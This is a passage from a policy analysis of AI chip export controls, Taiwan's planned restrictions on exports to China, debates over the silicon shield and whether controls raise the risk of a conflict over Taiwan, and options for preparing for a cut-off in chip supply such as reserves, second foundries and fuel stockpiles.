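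Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said on 12 October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its control list, which would make it a crime to send them to China without permission. He gave no start date (The Straits Times, *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, 2026). Under the existing Foreign Trade Act, the penalty would be up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both.

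The plan comes from Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States, in which Taiwan promised to cooperate more closely on export controls. The economy ministry wants to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). Some legislators want to go further, with a bill that would set a maximum sentence of 10 years and cover goods that reach China through other countries, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *台湾研议扩大先进半导体对陆出口管制* (2026). At a hearing on 2 November, some scholars argued that the ministry could add chips to its list under the current law, which would be faster.

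Taiwan may not fully align its controls with Washington's. One Taiwanese researcher advised the government to close gaps in its own list by reviewing the companies that Washington listed before 2022, but not to copy every US decision (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings*, 2026). Kung has said that wider controls affect the industry's interests and need review by several ministries. A Taiwanese law would also leave other routes to China open. Singapore has shown no interest in its own controls on AI chips (Hawkins and Wu, *Taiwan mulling curbs on AI chip exports to China*), though prosecutors there have charged suspected smugglers with fraud.

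### Which controls would work without Taiwan?

Taiwan's government and TSMC could each cooperate or refuse. The table shows what would happen if neither cooperated.

| Control | Who mainly enforces it | Effect if Taiwan did not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of chipmaking tools to China | US, Dutch and Japanese governments and toolmakers | Little change |
| Sales of high-bandwidth memory | US and South Korean memory makers | Little change |
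| Direct sales of Nvidia and AMD chips | The US chip designers | Little change |
| Licensed H200 sales | BIS and US testing laboratories | Works if the chips reach the United States |
| Compute that Chinese firms rent abroad | Chip sellers and data-centre owners | Somewhat weaker, because Taiwanese server makers hold some sales records |
| Smuggling of servers | Customs officers and prosecutors in several countries | Weaker |
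| Chinese designs at foreign foundries | TSMC and Samsung | Mostly fails at TSMC |

These rough judgements suggest that the limits on China's own chip production would best survive the loss of Taiwan's chips. SMIC lacks EUV machines because of Dutch and American decisions, which Taiwan cannot change. The controls on foundries seem most vulnerable, because no one outside TSMC sees a new design before the wafers are finished.

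TSMC would probably follow US rules even if the Taiwanese government refused to cooperate. Customers in China accounted for 11% of its revenue in 2024, about $9.9 billion, while its largest AI customers are American. Washington could also cut off the machines, parts and software that TSMC needs, and it has already made such supplies to TSMC's Nanjing plant conditional. After the November rule, Taiwan's economy ministry said that the American customers placing orders would apply for the US licences, and that it would help Taiwanese companies comply (聯合新聞網, *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了*, 2026).

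The threat of losing American tools would work less well if Beijing controlled TSMC, because Washington might have to choose between shutting down the plants and letting them serve China. The threat also does little to expose hidden buyers. TSMC has strong reasons to turn away Huawei, yet it made two to three million dies that reached the company, enough for 1 to 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs at two dies each. Without TSMC's checks on owners, packagers and shipping routes, US officials would again have to learn of such orders from a teardown, after the chips were in China.

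## Do export controls make a conflict over Taiwan more likely?

Export controls probably raise the risk of a conflict a little. They reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped and increase what it could gain by stopping them. The effect would be large only if Chinese leaders decided that AI was about to give the United States a lasting advantage and that cutting off Taiwan's chips would prevent it. There is little sign that they believe this now. Beijing has mostly responded to new controls with trade measures, and its large military exercises near Taiwan have usually followed political events.

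### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island from attack. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, from the Swedish think tank ISDP, divides it into two claims. China would hold back because a war would interrupt chip imports it depends on, and the United States would be more likely to defend Taiwan because it depends on the same industry. Taiwan's leaders still act on the idea. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes them as betting that the island's technology, from advanced chips to drone swarms, can deter Beijing.

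Taiwan's chip industry deters China from starting a war only if China depends on chips made there, a war would stop their production, and Chinese leaders care enough about the loss to hold back. A war would almost certainly stop production, even if China won. Export controls reduce China's dependence on the chips. Critics of the deterrence argument doubt that Chinese leaders care enough about losing them.

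China would also lose more than chips. A year's stoppage of Taiwan's foundries would cost them $42 billion and electronics makers $490 billion, about 12 times as much, according to an industry estimate cited in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* by Christopher McCallion (2022) of Defense Priorities, a US think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy. Customers in China paid TSMC about $9.9 billion in 2024, so at that ratio its chips support roughly $115 billion of revenue there. This illustrative figure is probably too low, because Chinese factories also build products with Taiwanese chips bought by foreign companies. But nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to CSIS figures in The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. Ships could take longer routes for some of that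 trade, but China would still face sanctions and military losses.

### How controls change China's calculation

In October 2022, three weeks after the United States announced its first broad chip controls, Ben Thompson asked in Stratechery's *Chips and China* what use TSMC would be to China once Chinese companies could no longer buy its most advanced chips. Access to those chips had given China a good reason to leave TSMC alone. That December, Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, similarly warned that if US policy shut China out of advanced chips entirely, it could leave China "with nothing to lose by invading" (Hsu 2022).

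Thompson also saw a possible gain for China in older chips, which the controls did not restrict. He put China's share of 28–45 nm chips at 19% in 2019 and thought it was approaching 30% by 2022. The US share was 6% in 2019. If a war destroyed TSMC, American companies would run short of the ordinary chips in cars and appliances while Chinese factories kept making them. Thompson still doubted there would be a war, because the two economies were so closely connected.

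Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, apply the argument to AI. They argue that the United States has a narrow lead in AI, which rests largely on chips from Taiwan that China cannot buy. Chinese leaders might conclude that American laboratories were close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a range of tasks) and that China could not keep up. They could then try to slow the United States, as Washington has tried to slow China. Taking Taiwan would both slow the United States and achieve unification.

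Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think several dates make the next few years more dangerous. Xi has told the military to be ready by 2027, the Communist Party holds its congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. But they say politics will matter most in any Chinese decision. China's economy is weak, its armed forces have had corruption scandals and little combat experience, and its leaders may think talk of artificial general intelligence is hype.

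Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, argued in the Wall Street Journal that if President Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins everything, the odds on seizing Taiwan are too good for Xi to pass up, as Newtalk's *美前眾議員指AI產業受台海關係牽動 籲加速對台軍售* (2026) reported. In October he added that a large US lead would give Xi reason to act now, because China might never catch up (World Journal's *美前議員示警：AI競賽恐促習近平奪台 拿台積電挾持全球*). Gallagher runs the defence business of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, so his company benefits when Washington takes this threat seriously. His argument also doesn't depend on export controls. Any US lead built on Taiwanese chips would give Xi the same motive, and lifting the controls would remove it only if China then caught up.

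The next table uses invented numbers to compare China's costs and gains with and without controls. The ordinary costs of a war to China, such as military losses, sanctions and lost trade, are set to 100. The political value of ruling Taiwan is set to 60, which is less than the cost of war because China has not attacked.

| Cost or gain for China | AI matters modestly, no controls | AI matters modestly, controls | AI is decisive, no controls | AI is decisive, controls |
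|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling Taiwan | +60 | +60 | +60 | +60 |
| Slowing US AI | 0 | +5 | +10 | +50 |
| Losing Taiwan's chips | −15 | −10 | −25 | −10 |
| Other costs of war | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Net result | −55 | −45 | −55 | 0 |

Without export controls, a cut-off of Taiwan's chips would do little to close China's AI gap with the United States, because Chinese AI companies would lose chips too, whereas under controls almost all the lost chips would have gone to American companies.

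If AI is modestly important, export controls improve the outcome of a war for China by 10 units, and war is still a very bad choice. If AI is decisive, they improve it by 55 units and war breaks even. The effect of controls therefore depends mainly on how much Beijing thinks an AI lead is worth, and much less on the chips China can no longer buy.

The answer also depends on how much a cut-off would slow US AI. By the earlier estimates, the US would still have about eight times China's compute after a year. If that halved China's gain from slowing US AI, from 50 to 25, war would again leave China 25 units worse off.

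The table assumes that China wins. If China had only an even chance of taking Taiwan, the expected political gain would fall to 30. The gain from slowing US AI would stay the same, because fighting would stop the factories whoever won. A long blockade would also stop the factories, and Bloomberg Economics expects one to cost China less than a war. Controls may therefore add more to the risk of a blockade than to the risk of an invasion.

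### Why many analysts doubt the effect

Most critics start from Beijing's political aims. China wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his personal legacy to unification, as Sherry Hsiao points out for the Council on Foreign Relations. In May 2026 Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries. The council's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* argues similarly that Taiwan's chips make using force more damaging for China but do not reduce its wish to control the island. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack despite the economic damage.

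This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks China would go to war *for* chips. It is less convincing against Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who agree that politics comes first. A constant aim can't explain why a government acts in one year and not another, but a change in what it would lose by acting might.

Hsiao's other evidence, that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on foreign foundries, supports both sides. It suggests that Beijing does not plan to capture TSMC's factories, but the less China uses them, the less it would lose if a war destroyed them.

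McCallion thinks Taiwan's chip industry can't be relied on to deter Beijing. He cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe war would cut China's GDP by 25–35% and America's by 5–10%. If China were willing to accept losses like that, losing access to Taiwan's chips would not stop it. If economic losses can deter China, it will probably wait until it can make its own chips. This argument shows that chips cannot guarantee Taiwan's safety, but they could still have a small effect, because a modest extra economic loss could matter to a leader who was nearly undecided.

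Captured factories would also be of little use to China. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) compares the chip supply chain to a testudo, a Roman formation of interlocked shields. TSMC's production depends on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, German lasers and optics, and mostly American design software. Any of these suppliers could stop production under a Chinese owner. McCallion quotes a US congressional commission's warning that a sudden shutdown would damage equipment and that repairs could take months or years.

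Controls on chipmaking tools make it more certain that China would struggle to run captured Taiwanese plants. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already license exports of these tools, so they could quickly extend the controls to those plants. The controls have also kept EUV machines out of mainland China, so it has no local stock of parts and few engineers who have worked with the machines.

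However, this removes only the motive to seize the factories. China could still want to deny their chips to the United States, and capturing the factories would cut off Nvidia's supply of processors from them even if China couldn't run them.

Pham and Scholten think controls weaken deterrence over time. Each restriction gives China another reason to replace its foreign suppliers. Washington also can't threaten a penalty it has already imposed, so the more trade it restricts in peacetime, the less China has left to lose by fighting. They expect China to have a working EUV machine no earlier than 2030. Until then, they write, China's dependence on foreign tools should still deter it.

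Their conclusion depends on the risk of war being spread fairly evenly over the short and long term. They acknowledge that someone who thought the danger was concentrated in the next few years might prefer to keep a technological lead now and accept weaker deterrence later. They also argue that Washington has not used its controls steadily enough to gain much time. It lifted limits on chip-design software in July 2025 and began licensing H200 sales in January 2026.

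In theory, China would have the most to lose from a war if it could buy advanced chips but not the machines to make them, because it would then depend on imported chips. The January 2026 licensing rule moved policy in this direction, but few of the licensed chips have reached Chinese buyers.

### The "Broken Nest" proposal

In *Broken Nest*, published a year before the broad chip controls, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed turning the silicon shield into an explicit threat. They thought that China could probably take Taiwan even if American forces intervened, and that threats to defeat an invasion were therefore losing credibility. They preferred deterrence by punishment, which means convincing an attacker that it would lose more than it gained even if it won.

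Under McKinney and Harris's plan, Taiwan and the United States would prepare to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. An automatic mechanism could trigger the destruction, so that Beijing could not hope for a last-minute change of mind. The United States and its allies would evacuate TSMC's engineers and give them refuge. Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip plants on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai, while Washington and allies such as South Korea prepared a ban on chip sales to China. As a precedent, McKinney and Harris cite Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to destroy the iron mines that supplied Germany.

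Under the plan, Washington would also reassure Beijing by stating clearly that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing would not fear losing the island by waiting. McKinney and Harris call this reducing the "costs of restraint".

They expect readers to object that China would ignore economic costs in pursuit of unification. They reply that Beijing has other goals that a ruined economy would put out of reach, including "socialist modernization" by 2035. They also quote Mao Zedong, who told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want Taiwan back then because it was "not wantable". They concede that Taiwan would find it hard to make the threat believable, but argue that a threat to start a war between nuclear powers might be even harder to believe and would do Taiwan much more harm if carried out.

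The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* sets out three objections:

- **Chips are not decisive for Beijing.** China would want Taiwan just as much if it were a poor farming society, so an island with ruined factories would not put it off.
- **The threat helps Chinese propaganda.** In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused Washington of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". If Taiwanese people came to believe this, they might be less willing to resist an invasion.
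- **Destruction is unnecessary.** The United States could make the factories useless to China by withholding machines, parts and servicing.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would weaken Taiwan's defence, because its armed forces need advanced chips to make missiles. The article proposes a chip embargo on China instead.

The strongest objection to destroying the factories seems to be that it is unnecessary. Withholding supplies would have much the same effect on China, and Taiwan would keep its factories if it survived. Destruction would be more certain if Washington made a peace deal that let China have the machines and parts, because China could then restart any factories it had captured intact.

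The proposal also suits today's conditions less well than those of 2021. A threat to destroy TSMC deters an attacker that needs TSMC's chips, but an attacker that mainly wanted to keep those chips from the United States would get what it wanted if Taiwan carried out the threat. Export controls have made China a little more like the second attacker. Some of the threat exists even without the proposal, since TSMC's former chairman has said an invasion would leave its plants inoperable and ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely.

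### Moving factories out of Taiwan

TSMC's expansion in Arizona would affect the risk of war even if there were no export controls. It reduces the damage that losing Taiwan's chips would do to the United States, but it may also reduce American willingness to fight. Pham and Scholten argue that a country with enough chip production of its own would sacrifice less to defend Taiwan's factories. Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real?* reports that commentators in Taiwan raised a similar worry when Washington pressed TSMC to build in America.

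Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears the opposite. TSMC's investment gives the United States a large economic interest in the company, and Goldstein thinks the investment may come to look like a bribe for military protection. Both concerns could be justified at different times. As long as Arizona's dies must go to Taiwan for packaging, each new American plant increases the US stake in the island. That stake would shrink once the American plants could operate on their own.

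Goldstein argues that protecting TSMC's factories can't justify going to war with China. McCallion agrees and considers chips largely irrelevant to whether the United States should defend Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics' figures support them on narrow economic grounds. It estimates that a war with China would reduce US output by about twice as much as a year-long blockade, so fighting to get the chips back would do more economic damage than going without them. The usual reply is that the possibility of American intervention, which Washington has long left open under a policy called strategic ambiguity, helps to prevent both war and blockade, and that successful deterrence does much less economic damage than either. McCallion answers that a military build-up to strengthen deterrence could push Beijing to attack before its chances got worse.

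American dependence on Taiwan's chips has not so far guaranteed American support. Trump temporarily blocked a military package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, using it as leverage with Xi, according to Mediafax's *SUA estimează că o invazie chineză în Taiwan este puțin probabilă*, which cites Reuters. The Taiwanese government's plan to criminalise unauthorised exports of AI chips to China suggests that it values American goodwill more than Chinese dependence on its chips.

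Spreading chip production beyond Taiwan could also give Beijing a reason to act sooner. If TSMC's foreign plants could supply most American demand, shutting down its Taiwanese plants would slow US AI much less. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick therefore think the period in which China could gain the most by acting is getting shorter, though they do not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

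The world's dependence on Taiwan's chips is falling slowly, which gives China only a weak reason to act soon. TSMC plans to build about 70% of its new plants in Taiwan, and by the earlier estimates, factories elsewhere could replace only about half of the chips planned for 2027 even in the fourth year of a cut-off. Waiting also helps China because its chips and armed forces should improve. Beijing would have a strong reason to act early only if it expected the US lead in AI to become permanent before then.

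### What Beijing has written and done

Written evidence of a link between chips and Chinese plans for Taiwan is thin. McCallion quotes a Chinese economist who said in 2022 that if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia, "we must seize TSMC". This was one person's view of a hypothetical case, given four months before the first broad chip controls. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) examines how China is thinking about ruling Taiwan. Its opening example is a 2024 paper in which a Xiamen think tank urged Beijing to set up a shadow government for the island immediately. That plan concerns political control, though scholars do not speak for the leadership.

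China officially presents chips as a reason for cooperation. When Gallagher said in October that AI gave Xi more reason to attack Taiwan, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that companies on both sides of the strait should work together more closely on semiconductors. China would probably say the same if it planned to destroy Taiwan's chip factories, so the statement is weak evidence of its intentions.

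Beijing's behaviour is more useful evidence. The table lists four rounds of US controls, with China's main trade response to each and the next major exercise or naval deployment around Taiwan.

| New US controls | Trade response | Next exercise or deployment | Political event just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December | April 2023 | Taiwan's president met the speaker of the US House |
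| October 2023 | Export licences for graphite, three days later | May 2024 | Lai Ching-te became Taiwan's president |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, one day later | December 2024 | Lai stopped in Hawaii and Guam |
| September 2025 | Wider controls on rare earths in October | December 2025 | Washington approved a large arms package for Taiwan |

The trade responses came quickly and usually targeted materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. The exercises mostly came months later and soon after a political event. The December 2024 naval deployment is ambiguous because it began about a week after the new controls and days after Lai's trip. The large exercise of November 2026 started before BIS released its latest rule.

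The table can't rule out a hidden effect, because exercises are public signals and China could prepare for a war without announcing why. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also read the rare-earth restrictions as a sign of China's growing willingness to escalate, and warn that this economic leverage may fade as other countries find new suppliers. While it lasts, Beijing can use it to answer export controls with much less harm to itself than a war would cause.

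American officials also emphasise politics. Reuters' sources said that China might consider using force in 2028 or later if Lai's party won a fourth consecutive presidential term, especially if Lai were re-elected. Lianhe Zaobao's *美企防务主管：AI竞争或增强北京攻台动机* reports that the US intelligence assessment of March 2026 described an attack as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure.

The best evidence that compute could drive a Chinese attack comes from a strategy game. In about a third of the most recent games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), compute was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and China invaded and took over TSMC's factories. In some games China could even restart them, which most of the analysts above consider unrealistic. The games show that people who imagine themselves in an AI race find the motive persuasive,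 but they are much weaker evidence of what Xi would do, because the players did not face the real consequences of war.

Events in 2026 are weak evidence against the idea that chip controls drive military pressure. Chinese exercises were more limited in 2025 than in earlier years, according to Reuters' sources, and increased again in 2026, after Washington had begun to license H200 sales. The evidence is weak because few of those chips arrived. Xi's anti-corruption campaign probably explains more of the pattern, because it disrupted the armed forces' preparations and reduced the Central Military Commission, which commands them, from seven active members to two.

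## How could governments prepare for a cut-off and respond to one?

Governments could do far more before a cut-off than during one, because once exports stopped they could do little more than share out the chips they already had. In December 2023 a US House committee found that no federal office had primary responsibility for planning the economic response to a conflict with China. *Economic Warfare and Crisis Contingency Planning* (Bromley and Freymann, 2025) still quoted that finding in April 2025.

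One way to compare preparations is by how much of the normal flow of new chips they would replace. American buyers would normally add about 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, or 5 million a month. The table uses that rate, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Measure | Normal US additions it would replace | Rough cost | Conflict with export policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve of 1 million H100-equivalents | 6 days | $16 billion | Competes with sales abroad for the same chips |
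| First call on chips licensed for China | 5 days at most | Lost sales for chip designers | Would end most licensed sales |
| One design ready at a second foundry | Up to a month in the first year | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars | Little |
| Tools for one new fab, a year early | About 6 weeks | $15 billion or more | Little |
| One more month of fuel in Taiwan | Up to a month | About $3 billion, plus storage | None |

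### A reserve of chips

Nvidia earned $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 and probably shipped six or seven million H100-equivalents, so each one cost roughly $16,000, including networking equipment. A reserve of one million would cost $16 billion. Covering a month would cost $80 billion, and covering the 56 million the US would lose in the first year would cost about $900 billion.

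The reserve would also go out of date quickly. If yearly additions keep growing 2.5-fold, a million H100-equivalents would cover six days of additions in 2027, just over two days in 2028 and one day in 2029. If the price of compute fell by 30% a year, the government could buy the same reserve a year later for $11 billion, nearly $5 billion less. An H100 rents for over $15,000 a year, so by leaving a million of them idle, the government could forgo about as much in rent each year as it paid for them.

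A more basic problem is that a reserve might not add any chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded in May that chip production had replaced electric power as the tightest limit on AI compute. When buyers take everything that factories can make, each chip the government stores is one that a data centre would otherwise have installed and kept using after a cut-off. A reserve therefore helps only if the government's orders lead to extra production, or if the government needs chips under its own control.

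The better reason for a government to reserve chips is to control them in an emergency, which doesn't require storing them. A government could buy chips, let researchers or companies use them, and keep the right to take them back in an emergency. Fortune (2025) described South Korea's plan to secure 10,000 GPUs in 2025 as a strategic reserve, but the plan's aim was to keep the country competitive in AI.

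Governments can't stockpile ordinary chips like oil, because industry uses far too many kinds. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*, from a 2023 working group on chips and Taiwan, suggests studying a small "smart" stockpile run with private companies. It also proposes that the Pentagon buy several years' supply of chips for important weapons, and that firms get a 25% tax credit on chip inventories beyond 45 days. A carmaker that used $1 billion of chips a year and held 90 days' worth would get a credit of about $31 million. That inventory would protect car production, but a cloud company has little reason to hold 90 days of GPUs that lose value every month.

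A reserve of high-bandwidth memory would add little for the United States, because packaging outside Taiwan would probably run short before memory did. It would be more useful to stockpile the base dies that TSMC makes for the newest memory. They are small, and a stock of them in South Korea would let memory makers keep supplying memory for Rubin GPUs while TSMC's Taiwanese plants were closed.

### First call for domestic buyers

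The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its defence bill in October 2025, would have given American buyers priority before a cut-off. According to Mondaq, a company seeking a licence to export advanced chips would have had to certify that it had offered them to Americans first and had no backlog of American orders. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips* adds that the company would have had to give at least 15 business days' public notice. If Nvidia had wanted to sell 10,000 H200s to Alibaba and an American cloud company had asked for 4,000 of them, Nvidia would have had to serve the American company first, and any other unfilled American orders could have blocked the rest of the sale.

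David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, urged senators to remove the provision, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the provision would revive parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and cover even older GPUs. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that it would lower the value of US chips abroad, because foreign buyers would know during negotiations that an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute.

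Congress dropped the provision, but the January 2026 licensing rule kept a weaker version of it. A 25% tariff announced at the same time also favours US buyers. It applies to imported chips in the same performance range but exempts those for US data centres, research and start-ups, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Giving American buyers priority on chips bound for China would do little to prepare for a cut-off. The roughly 880,000 chips that Washington has approved for Chinese buyers equal only about five days of the computing power the US normally adds. A rule covering all exports would provide more. If American buyers took a tenth of the 23 million H100-equivalents that other countries would normally receive in 2027, they would gain about two weeks of normal additions. But the rule would take most of those chips from allies that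 supply machines and chemicals America's own factories need.

### Second foundries, tools and fuel

Moving a large processor to another foundry takes years, so a design prepared in advance would be most valuable in the first year of a cut-off. If Samsung or Intel could make 10,000 wafers a month of a ready design, and finished chips started to arrive after four months, the first year's output would be about 4.8 million H100-equivalents. That would roughly double the output expected from factories outside Taiwan, as long as packaging companies could handle the extra chips.

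However, each company would pay for its own second design while competitors shared the benefit of a safer supply. The costs are not public, but a reasonable guess is hundreds of millions of dollars per design. Tesla's order from Samsung is a partial step towards a second source. A government could pay part of the cost, which might be the cheapest preparation it could make outside Taiwan.

Stored tools would help only if a finished building were ready for them. According to the Hoover Institution, equipment makes up well over half the cost of a new fab, which implies at least $15 billion of equipment for a leading-edge plant. Opening such a plant a year early would add about 7 million H100-equivalents. Spare parts are much cheaper to stockpile and could prevent the loss of an existing line, but some chemicals, including photoresist, last only months in storage.

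Stockpiling fuel in Taiwan looks like the best value of any preparation. TSMC spends about $3 billion a year on electricity and accounts for about 8% of the island's use. At the same prices, a month of electricity for the whole island costs roughly $3 billion, while a month of AI chip production is worth about $110 billion.

In April 2026, Taiwan's chip industry association asked the government to build up stocks of LNG and helium, when the island had about 11 days' supply of LNG and no strategic reserve of helium (VnEconomy's *Ngành chip Đài Loan kêu gọi tích trữ helium, LNG* (2026)). The association's chairman is also a senior vice-president of TSMC.

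Taiwan's government has put more effort into finding new suppliers than into storing fuel. *Gas supply secure through March, minister says amid rationing fears* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes its three-stage plan for a long closure of Hormuz: redirect cargoes from countries such as the United States and Australia, swap cargoes with Japan and South Korea, then buy on the open market. The state oil company also plans to invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan project and buy 6 million tonnes of LNG a year, starting in 2032 at the earliest (Focus Taiwan, *台湾中油、アラスカLNG600万トンを毎年調達へ 経済部が発表 最大44億米ドルを投資*, 2026). Finding other suppliers worked for the Hormuz closure. By 9 March the economy minister had secured 20 of the 22 cargoes he said Taiwan needed for March and April (Tseng and Lin, *Taiwan's natural gas supply sufficient through April, minister says*, 2026). It would not work against a blockade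 of Taiwan, which would stop cargoes from anywhere.

Nuclear power would help more, because a reactor can run for over a year on one load of fuel. In March, President Lai said that the state power company would begin the procedures for restarting two nuclear plants. Fuel would still be useless in an invasion, and in a blockade it would save chip supply only if the factories also had enough chemicals and the finished chips could be flown out. But fuel would reduce what China could gain from a quarantine or blockade, while a warehouse of GPUs in Texas would reduce it only slightly.

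### Selling chips to China before a cut-off

China would keep every chip it bought before a cut-off. If Chinese companies bought a million H200s at $16,000 each just before deliveries stopped, they would pay $16 billion, of which the US government would take $4 billion. After a year of the cut-off, China would have about 5.8 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.8 million, and the US lead would be about 7 to 1 instead of 8.4 to 1.

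National compute totals may understate the effect. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China can keep up by concentrating enough compute in one laboratory, without matching America's total. A million H200s would fill ten clusters of 100,000 chips, each large enough to train a model as big as Grok 4 in under 90 days.

The case for selling AI chips to China is that it would make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that America keeps its advantage by having the world's developers build on its chips, and about half of AI developers are estimated to be in China. Nvidia would profit from the sales, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) points out. Dependence could also help deter an attack on Taiwan, but only if Beijing allows it to develop. By late 2025 China had banned its biggest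 technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to almost nothing.

The prospect of losing future chip deliveries would deter China from acting against Taiwan, while the chips it has already received would make a cut-off easier to bear. A steady flow of small deliveries would therefore deter China more than one big sale. Renting chips to China would be a stronger deterrent still, because an American cloud company can disconnect a Chinese customer in a day. Washington has instead approved chip sales while limiting rentals. The rental limits make sense if the aim is to slow Chinese AI now, but they give up some leverage in a crisis.

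### Choices during a cut-off

**Ending licensed sales** would be the first and easiest decision. In *On Day One*, a plan for the economic response to a Taiwan crisis, Bromley and Freymann (2024) expect Washington to tighten controls on semiconductors and other critical goods in every plausible case. Existing licence conditions would stop most new sales, because no exporter could truthfully certify that American buyers had enough chips. Officials would only need to suspend licences already granted. That could keep several hundred thousand chips in the United States, as many as are normally added in a few days.

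Under the same plan, Bromley and Freymann would keep trade with China in ordinary goods open at first, then raise tariffs or tighten quotas over several years until imports from China reached zero. America bought $427 billion of Chinese goods in 2023, and a sudden stop to all trade would cause shortages and inflation at home. The United States, Japan, Britain and other close allies would set up a joint board to help countries that Beijing punished. Bromley and Freymann admit that even this plan might be politically impossible if Taiwan gave in without a shot being fired.

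**Rationing** would be harder. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president prioritise defence orders and allocate scarce goods, though Congress must periodically renew its main powers. A president could use it to decide who received the roughly 4 million new H100-equivalents that would reach the US in the first year. About 1.9 million of those would only replace failed chips. The remaining 2.1 million would equal less than two weeks of normal additions, so the important decisions would concern the 38 million already installed.

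In a cut-off, the armed forces would probably get chips first, and they might not need many. Even 5% of the installed stock would be 1.9 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Katie Caroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *The US Military Needs a Commercial Backup Plan* that access to commercial GPUs could let the military retrain an important model in days instead of weeks. The Pentagon could sign contracts for that access in peacetime. An expert quoted in the National Academies' *Why Experts Are Calling for a New Strategy* advises the Pentagon to work with chip designers so it can order each new generation early.

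After meeting the military's needs, Washington would have to choose between cloud customers and AI laboratories. It could leave that to prices, which would quickly move compute to whoever could pay most, but an advertising system might then outbid a hospital or a university. Or it could reserve a fixed share for public services and research and let prices allocate the rest. Sanders, Egan and Madigan (2026), in *American AI companies can't get enough chips*, already argue that scarcity gives the United States more reason to put every chip to its highest-value use, and want Congress to spend more on computing for researchers whom rising prices may shut out. Either way, officials would need to know who held which chips. The Hoover working group proposed a federal data office for the chip market, similar to the one that tracks energy.

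Allies would have a strong claim too, because American fabs depend on their supplies. If Washington cut allied customers off from American clouds and their governments slowed exports in return, the United States could lose more compute than it saved.

**Stopping parts and servicing** for Chinese factories would work slowly. Without Taiwan, China might make about 1 million H100-equivalents in the first year, so halving its output would deny it only 500,000. If Chinese output was heading for 15 million a year by the fourth year, the same measure would deny it over 7 million. The speed of the effect is uncertain. SMIC kept expanding after American engineers left Chinese plants in 2022, but it could still get Dutch and Japanese help with many machines. An effective ban would need the Dutch and Japanese governments to join.

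The best time to impose the ban would depend on the crisis. In an invasion, there would be little reason to wait. In a quarantine, threatening the ban might achieve more than imposing it, because Beijing could still save its factories by letting ships through. For the threat to be credible, Washington would have to agree the terms with Tokyo and The Hague beforehand.

### Controls behind a quarantine

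A quarantine could leave American export controls in force but unenforceable. In the version Bromley and Freymann describe, ships and planes would have to clear customs at a mainland port on their way to or from Taiwan. A shipment of Nvidia processors bound for Texas might then land in Shanghai, where Chinese officials could inspect, delay or keep it. Companies could refuse to send chips that way, but this would turn a partial interruption into a complete one.

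Enforcement of export controls in Taiwan would also weaken. Checks on hidden Chinese buyers rely on TSMC and Taiwanese investigators. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) reports that in June 2026 those investigators searched the offices of Super Micro, its distributor and a data-centre operator over suspected server diversion. A government short of fuel and under pressure from Beijing would have less time for such cases.

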